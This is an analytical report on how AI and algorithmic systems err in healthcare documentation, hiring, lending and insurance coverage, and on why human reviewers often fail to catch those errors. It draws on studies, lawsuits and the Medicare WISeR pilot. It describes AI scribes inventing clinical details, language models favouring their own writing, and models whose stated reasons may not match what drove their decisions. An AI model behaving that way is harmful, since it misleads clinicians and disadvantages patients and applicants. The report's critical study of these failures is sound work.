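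The best figures for real visits come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate 356 AI-drafted notes from July and August 2024. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and inventions in 11.5%. Another 9.3% included something that was said during the visit but didn't belong in the note, or was attributed to the wrong person. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. For example, one draft included an instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and rated their own visits, usually from memory a few hours later, so they may have missed some omissions.

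The more recent *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, using recordings and invented scenarios with no real patients. The study collected 565 notes in June and August 2026. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, two others tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this review. A physician on the team confirmed 20 of 21 errors in a random sample, and an outside clinician confirmed all 12 in another.

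Wrong details made up 33.5% of the errors, additions 29.3% and omissions 23.1%. One scribe recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the three products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

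Some of these errors would be rarer in a hospital. The scribes had no access to patient records and sometimes invented a name or sex that a record would have supplied. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

### Why published error rates disagree

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instructions they gave the reviewing model. They had it review 1,295 possible errors, keeping the model, evidence and settings the same. Instructed to reject an error if it defensibly could, the model upheld 9.3% of them, compared with 79.0% under lenient instructions. In the sample they reviewed again, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Some difference is reasonable because the instructions describe different standards, but a buyer who sees only the final error rate can't tell which standard produced it.

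The unit matters as well. A large evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises, found inventions in 1.47% of sentences. That sounds rare, but a note has many sentences. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one invention in a 30-sentence note would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower. In the evaluation, 44% of the inventions were judged serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, although a good note should omit some details.

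Fox and colleagues compared their audit with four earlier ones. Omissions made up 23.1% of all errors in theirs and between 54% and 86% in the others. Yet they found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. Omissions probably vary so much as a share of errors because reviewers disagree about what a note must contain. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six scribes it tested, though it rated every product's notes good or excellent.

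Omissions are harder to correct than inventions because the clinician has to remember what is missing. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes content that the model dropped from content that was never in the recording, such as something a doctor saw but didn't mention. A camera may help with the second kind. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe with video of simulated medication histories omitted only 10 of 2,160 details, but it got another 36 wrong.

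Doctors also make mistakes in notes, so a fair test compares AI scribes with them. The Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human notes higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). For a visit about back pain, the humans averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, The Hospitalist reported. NEJM Clinician reported that some recordings were deliberately difficult, with accents, background noise or masks. The clinicians only had to write notes, though, while a doctor in a clinic is also treating the patient. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own comparison, which found invented text in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of those that physicians wrote for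 the same visits.

More capable models still invent details. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each invented about three details per run, and Claude Opus 5 was the least restrained of the four. Many of the medication errors were wrong guesses at a drug's generic name, which does not appear on the prescription. The task differs from summarising a conversation, but in both the model fills gaps it could have left blank.

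### Résumé screeners that prefer AI writing

Applicants often use a language model to improve a résumé, and the employer may use the same model to judge it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether the model favours its own writing.

The researchers started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They removed the summary at the top of each one and had a model write a new summary from the rest of the résumé, which they left unchanged. They then gave the model only the two summaries and asked it to pick the stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so neither candidate was better qualified. Language models can favour the first option or the longer one, so the researchers shuffled the order and told the models to keep to a typical length.

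They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo), DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of LLaMA. They measured bias as

P(chosen | written by the model) − P(chosen | written by a human),

so a model with no preference scores zero. After adjusting for features of the writing such as vocabulary and tone, the larger models scored between 67% and 82%. A score of 82%, which GPT-4o had, means choosing its own summary about 91 times in 100. Mistral-7B scored 28%, and the smallest LLaMA model showed no preference for its own work.

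The models may choose their own summaries because those summaries are better, and a statistical adjustment can't capture everything that makes writing good. The researchers therefore asked people to compare some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest LLaMA model consistently chose their own summaries even when people had preferred the human-written one.

The evidence that the models favour their own writing over that of other models is weaker than the evidence that they favour AI writing in general. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against LLaMA, but none of the models showed a statistically significant preference when human judgments were the standard. Either kind of preference would put someone who writes their own résumé at the same disadvantage.

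The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with the model's. The same model had to choose four of the ten entries, so an unbiased model would on average pick two of each kind. Entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If those figures are ratios, entries with the model's summary took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. If they are differences between selection rates, which is how the study describes its earlier results, those entries took about 2.6 to 3.5.

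A simulation like this can't show how many people have lost interviews. Real candidates differ in experience, which may matter more than style, and they don't compete against an AI-written copy of themselves. They also use many different models, often to edit their own words. When the study tested editing, most models still had the preference, though it was generally weaker. An employer's system might judge the whole résumé against a particular job, and a recruiter might change the shortlist. To measure the effect on hiring, researchers would need an employer's real applications and decisions.

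Simple changes reduced the bias. Telling the models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the résumé cut it from 79% to 30% for LLaMA, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one cut it to between 23% and 30%. However, the two small models can outvote the large one and may be worse at recognising a good candidate, so an employer would need to check that the combined vote still selects good candidates.

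The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show whether newer ones have the same preference. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones, which is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away.

### General models and a purpose-built one

A July 2025 study by Anzenberg and colleagues compared nine general language models with the hiring model sold by their employer, Eightfold. Eightfold's model was more accurate than all nine, which performed similarly, with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. According to the study, an employer could screen 1,000 applicants with GPT-4o for about $10.50.

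The general models also selected racial groups much less evenly than Eightfold's did. Their lowest impact ratios by race were between 0.640 and 0.809, and only DeepSeek R1 was above the four-fifths (0.8) guideline. GPT-4o selected men and women at almost the same rate but had a ratio of 0.774 by race, so a model that passes a test on one characteristic may still fail on another. When the researchers combined race and sex, all nine general models fell below 0.8.

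These gaps appeared even though the software had removed names and contact details, and the prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to judge anyone by race or sex. A low ratio doesn't show which groups are affected. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian, 68.5% of White, 65.9% of Black and 59.3% of Native American candidates. Its ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates. The ratio between Black and White candidates was 0.96.

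Eightfold's model had an advantage because it had learned from past hiring outcomes, while the general models received only a prompt. The test data also came from Eightfold. If recruiters could see the model's scores when they decided whom to interview, the scores would have influenced the outcomes they were supposed to predict. The comparison is still a good reason not to use an untested general model to screen résumés, but it is weaker evidence for buying Eightfold's product. It also covers only models available by mid-2025.

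### Loan decisions that change with the neighbourhood

Researchers can test mortgage decisions in a similar way, by keeping the finances the same and changing one detail. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) took real US applications and made two versions of each, one for a home in a minority census tract (a small area used for population statistics) and one for a home in a White tract. Four language models then decided whether to approve each loan.

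Three of the models refused the minority-tract version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. At that largest gap, a model that refused 20% of the White-tract applications would refuse about 41% of identical ones from minority tracts. The experiment changed the neighbourhood but not the applicant's stated race, so it shows that such a gap can arise even when a lender removes race from the file. The tract works as a proxy for race, like the college in the earlier lending example, but these models had the association without being trained on a lender's defaults.

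Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help, and in some conditions it widened the gap. The instruction also increased the disparity in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for a refusal. A borrower who receives that reason in an adverse action notice has nothing to correct or dispute, and a lender that audits only approval rates would miss this disparity. The models' reasons also matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, and often slightly worse for the minority-tract versions. A language model generates its reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason may not describe what drove the decision.

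The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama adapted for finance. All are small and most are from 2024, so the results may not apply to the larger models a lender could buy in late 2026. The results also don't show that any lender has used a language model to make the final decision. A lender considering doing so can repeat the experiment with its own model and instructions, changing only the tract and comparing both the decisions and the reasons.

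## Human reviewers who do not catch the errors

Human review is a good safeguard against software mistakes only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake and is free to correct it. When software makes a mistake, deployers often respond that a person makes the final decision. Ontario's minister said this about errors in AI scribes' notes, and health insurers say it about refused claims.

### What a reviewer needs

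A reviewer needs enough time to look at the case. They also need information that doesn't come from the software, such as the patient's chart, because a summary written by the software will usually support its own conclusion. Finally, they need the authority to overrule the software without facing consequences such as a worse performance rating or an hour of extra paperwork.

Even then, reviewers make mistakes of their own. Let e be the share of cases the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of cases still wrong after the review is

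e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but spoils 5% of its correct outputs. After review, 4% of cases still contain the software's errors and 4.5% contain errors the reviewer introduced, so the error rate falls only to 8.5%. If a better version is wrong in only 2% of cases and the reviewer works as before, the error rate after review is 0.8% + 4.9% = 5.7%, nearly three times the software's own.

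Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own judgment or the evidence points to a different answer. Reviewers of accurate software tend to learn to leave its outputs alone. They then wrongly change fewer correct outputs, but they can also catch fewer errors, because someone who sees 49 correct outputs for every wrong one has little reason to keep looking.

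### Experiments with wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 US hospital clinicians. They read cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including the history, test results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. For some cases they also saw a model's predictions. Some of these predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

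| What clinicians saw besides the case | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% |
| Ordinary predictions | 75.9% |
| Ordinary predictions with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% |
| Biased predictions with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased predictions did much more harm than the ordinary ones did good. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. For the biased models, they highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have warned the clinicians. But showing the explanations led to an improvement of only about 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

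Many of these clinicians followed the model even though they could see the evidence and faced no penalty for disagreeing. But they were answering an online survey and might have taken more care with a real patient. The bias was also cruder than a hospital would likely encounter.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in hiring. The 528 participants, who were recruited online and were not professional recruiters, chose applicants for 16 occupations. With no AI recommendations, or neutral ones, they picked White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

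The candidates were equally qualified, so following the recommendation never meant picking someone worse. The bias was visible only across many choices, and a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time would have the same difficulty noticing it, however conscientious. An employer can compare selection rates over hundreds of shortlists, so checking for bias is a job for the employer rather than for each recruiter.

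Doctors who review AI-written text catch some kinds of error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents written either from templates, as usual, or by a language model whose draft a doctor then edited. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

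Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts and removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record. But they corrected only six of the 22 errors that the model made when expanding abbreviations.

Doctors may notice an invented symptom more easily than a wrongly expanded abbreviation because the symptom clashes with what they remember of the child, while the wrong expansion looks like ordinary medical language. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. To notice the wrong one, the doctor has to go back to the original note, which the draft was meant to make unnecessary.

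The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. But the trial had only 58 AI-assisted records, so the true share of such records with a serious discrepancy could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also took place in only one department. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well.

Checking properly also uses up some of the time that the software saves. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients.

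A small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, compared doctors who edited AI drafts with doctors who wrote from scratch. The editors finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and took longer on referral letters. If a hospital buys such a tool to fit in more patients, its doctors may therefore have too little time to review the drafts properly.

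### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna gave its reviewers almost no time to review claims, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went into a batch for a company doctor to refuse.

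A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The reporters obtained internal records showing that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full-time over the same two months. The doctors had the authority to approve a claim, but 1.2 seconds is not long enough to open and read a patient's file, which could have provided independent information.

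Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures by checking that doctors have submitted the right codes. It also said that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that the system is simple sorting technology with no AI.

The last point is probably fair, since matching two codes requires no learned model, but it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature added. As Cigna said, treatment had already happened, so the harm was financial. A patient might get a bill for a few hundred dollars that the insurer should have paid. We can't tell from the 1.2 seconds how many refusals were wrong, because many of the mismatched codes may have been good reasons not to pay, but the doctors could not have told the good reasons from the bad ones in that time.

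### nH Predict and the length of a stay

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is harder to judge, because the company maintains that its doctors consider each case. It concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. After leaving hospital, some patients need weeks of nursing or physical therapy in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer pays only while a patient needs skilled care every day, so someone must decide when that need ends. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, since renamed Home & Community Care, manages these stays.

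UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how nH Predict is used. The tool uses past experience with similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much therapy they will need, how far they will recover and where they will go next. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work on continuing stays. They can approve more days but can't refuse them. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is still necessary, the case goes to one of naviHealth's roughly 122 medical directors, who are doctors. According to the company, only these doctors refuse coverage, and they do so without relying on nH Predict.

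Even if all of that is true, the tool can affect who loses coverage, because coordinators use it to help schedule reviews. Suppose two patients will each need 20 days of care, but nH Predict projects 14 for one and 20 for the other. If the coordinator follows the projections, the first patient faces a review, and perhaps a refusal, six days earlier. The doctor who decides on coverage may not know about the projection. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment.

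Reporting by STAT suggests that employees could be punished for using that judgment. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Ross and Herman reported that the company's goal for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed the goal risked discipline or dismissal.

One percent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the goal applied to a coordinator's average rather than to each patient, one patient could stay four days longer, but others would have to leave early to compensate. In either case, coordinators would have had the authority to disagree with the tool but a personal reason not to. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

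The case reached court in November 2023 as *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Gene Lokken, who has since died, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company accepts that Lokken was still receiving physical therapy in early July, that appeals were made for him, and that his plan did not cover services after the refusal, but it denies liability.

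In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. Both rest on plan documents stating that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining case is therefore about whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not how accurate nH Predict is or whether a particular patient needed more care.

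On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The records include documents about nH Predict, material on the company's AI review board, and the names of staff involved in refusing coverage to 300 patients, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. They also include performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and medical directors, which UnitedHealth had called irrelevant. The reviews and pay data could show whether staff were worse off for departing from nH Predict's projections, though the law firm expects the documents to stay out of public view.

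Some of the records go back to January 2017, before UnitedHealth used the tool. The judge wanted them as a baseline because a US Senate subcommittee had reported in 2024 that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022.

That increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much effect the software had, because UnitedHealth brought in a new company, with its own staff and procedures, along with the tool. The year 2020 is also an awkward baseline. Early in the pandemic, insurers could suspend prior authorisation, the requirement to get approval before treatment, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

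By early December 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent everyone affected, and schedules the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### What a 90% reversal rate can show

The best-known number in the case is nH Predict's "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes it circulating again as breaking news in September 2026. It comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed. Most patients don't appeal, so the number is based on a small and unusual group.

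Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, ten patients appeal, and nine win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the error rate across all 1,000 refusals could be anywhere from 0.9%, if the insurer was right about all 990 patients who didn't appeal, to 99.9%, if it was wrong about all of them.

The 990 cases that were not appealed may differ from the ten that were. Families are more likely to appeal when a refusal looks plainly wrong, so the reversal rate would overstate the share of wrong refusals among the rest. But some of the sickest patients may have nobody to appeal for them.

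The gap is similar nationally. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 93 were at least partly reversed and 885 were never appealed. The figures cover all types of prior authorisation, whether or not AI was used.

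A reversal does not always prove a mistake, either. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, both the refusal and the later approval could have been correct, although the patient still had to wait.

Refusal rates can mislead as well. In 2024, UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests, the highest share among the large insurers that KFF compared, and Elevance Health refused 4.2%, the lowest. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance received 3.0, so both refused about 13 requests for every 100 members.

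An insurer could measure its error rate by choosing refusals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and having independent doctors review the full records. If they examined 200 and found 40 wrong, the estimate would be 20%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. The 300 refusals in the Lokken order might support such an estimate if they are a random sample.

Without a sample like this, reviewers get very little feedback. A wrong refusal that nobody appeals looks the same in the insurer's records as a correct one, so a doctor who makes many wrong refusals may still appear to be an excellent reviewer.

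### Medicare's pilot in six states

In January 2026, the US government began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed approval in advance. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It excludes emergency services.

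Under Medicare's WISeR Model, a doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. In both cases a private technology company does the review, using tools such as machine learning. According to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, software can't refuse a request by itself; a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible, so clinicians review the decisions most likely to hurt patients.

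That requirement specifies who must review a refusal, but a clinician could satisfy its wording in the few seconds that Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on each case. CMS could strengthen it by requiring the companies to record how long each clinician spends on a review and how often they overrule the software.

The companies also have a reason to refuse, because they receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews and earn nothing from an approval. Medicare pays the contractors that normally process its claims for the cost of reviewing them. *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (GAO, 2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from those contractors to the companies, because the contractors must follow the companies' determinations. GAO was deciding whether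 the government should have submitted the pilot to Congress, and found that it should have. It did not find that the companies had refused anyone improperly.

CMS has tried to offset the incentive. A company loses its payment if a patient wins an appeal, and it bears the cost of another review each time a doctor resubmits a request. CMS also audits decisions, pays companies less if they score low on quality, and can remove a company that is often wrong. But low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records.

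Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal and refuses 100 requests, 20 of them wrongly. If nobody appeals or resubmits, it earns $10,000, or $9,000 after the largest quality cut. If it had approved those 20 requests, it would have earned $8,000. Even after the largest cut, the wrong refusals remain profitable unless patients and doctors contest them or CMS threatens to end the contract.

The roughly 1,000 pages that EFF released in September 2026 show a chaotic start. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but one request was pending for 83 days. Innovaccer, which handled requests in Ohio, warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Doctors in Ohio later complained of long waits, and one described three patients crying while they waited for a decision on a procedure for spinal fractures. These complaints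 came from a feedback form, so they don't show how common such waits were.

Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. In Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes, which cover mostly different services, the refusal rate was 22.9% in 2024, according to KFF. Virtix's rate is higher, but a pilot aimed at wasteful services should have more refusals. EFF points out that little is known about the companies' AI systems, so it is unclear how many of these refusals began with a software recommendation.

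CMS was also worried and sent letters to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. It told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all, which it blamed on technical problems that did not affect its clinical reviews. A doctor who receives a blank letter, or none, can't tell what to correct before trying again.

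The letters don't show that anyone lost care they needed. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

The first study to measure the pilot's effect on treatment appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October. Researchers used health records from 2024 to June 2026 to compare the six states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell 15% below the expected level and other targeted services fell by nearly 20%, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). These declines were largest in the first three months, when the delays were also worst.

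*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) adds that the use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The records also include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger than 15%. If half of the injections went to patients outside the pilot and nothing changed for them, the drop among patients in the pilot would be 30%.

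Fewer injections could mean that reviewers stopped useless ones, that patients gave up waiting, or that doctors no longer thought it worth requesting them. The study's lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Finding out would require reviewing individual patients' records, including those of patients whose doctors never submitted a request.

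Congress may end the pilot before anyone does this. In June, a House committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary funding law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

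## One vendor's software screening for many employers

Recruiters can correct a screening program's mistakes only in the applications that reach them. At large employers, software filters out many applications first, and that software often comes from one of a few vendors. As of May 2023, more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. An applicant who encounters one recruiter's bias can try another company, but if the bias is in a vendor's model, the next company may be using the same vendor.

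*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines how applicants are affected when many employers use the same vendor's screening software. It uses records from the vendor pymetrics, covering 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion. Pymetrics shared the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it request the removal of confidential information but gave it no veto over the findings.

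### How pymetrics built and tested its models

Applicants to pymetrics's clients play 12 or 16 short online games. One involves popping balloons and is supposed to measure tolerance for risk, while others measure traits such as processing speed and altruism. The software turns the way a person plays into a list of numbers, which it stores and reuses if the person applies within 330 days for another job that pymetrics screens.

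For each role, the employer had at least 50 of its current employees play the games. The model learned to distinguish these employees from random players in pymetrics's database, so it scored applicants on how closely they resembled people the employer already had. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and a threshold of 0.5 separated "recommend" from "do not recommend".

On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and nobody could have read them all. The assumption is reasonable, but the data don't include which applicants the employers interviewed or hired.

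The company also tried to keep its models from discriminating. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues inspected the process in the summer of 2020 and described it in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000, who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. Every group needed an impact ratio of at least 0.8, both when the top 50% of scores passed and when the top 30% did. If no model met the standard, pymetrics released none.

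The auditors fed the code deliberately skewed employee data and could not get a biased model past the test. A data scientist could have skipped the test by hand, but had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a colleague then reviewed. (pymetrics paid for the audit, before seeing the results, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there.)

These checks took place before anyone applied for the job. pymetrics (2023) told customers that it also frequently checked results for real applicants, since the applicant pool can change them, but Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to audit those later checks. A model can pass the checks on a balanced sample from a database and still fail them on the people who apply to be software developers at one bank, much as Epic's sepsis model did worse at some hospitals than at others.

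### How pooling hides a disparity

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths guideline. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately, because an applicant for one job doesn't benefit from fair treatment in another.

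Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted it as showing "adverse impact", the guidelines' term, if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant. For the second condition they calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96, which chance alone would seldom produce.

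Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Warehouse job | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Both jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 0.93 | 1.8 |

For the finance job, p is 0.5, so the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.01) = 0.05, and z is 0.20/0.05 = 4. The job fails both parts of the test. An auditor who saw only the last row would find nothing wrong, because the warehouse job has four times as many applicants and dilutes the gap. The result also depends on how many people apply for the finance job itself. With 20 applicants in each group instead of 200, the same rates would give a z of 1.3, and the job would not count.

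The gap would disappear completely if the warehouse model favoured Black applicants. Bana describes roughly that pattern in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Dilution probably matters more than this offsetting in the real data, because only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants.

Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed it. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of all the applications Black applicants submitted. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications. Only six positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants.

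With hundreds of tests, some positions will look bad by chance. The researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, or about four of the 82. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions, or 17.6%.

The 25.9% is a share of applications, not applicants, and many of those applications succeeded. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) misstates the figure in its headline as "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias". If Black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications would have gone through, or about 7% of all applications from Black applicants. That 7% is a better measure of how many recommendations were at stake.

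Grouping similar jobs together still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematics, 16.7% of the tested positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% in sales. But when the researchers combined the positions within each occupational group, the impact ratio for Black applicants was above 0.8 in every group except architecture and engineering, where they could test only eight positions.

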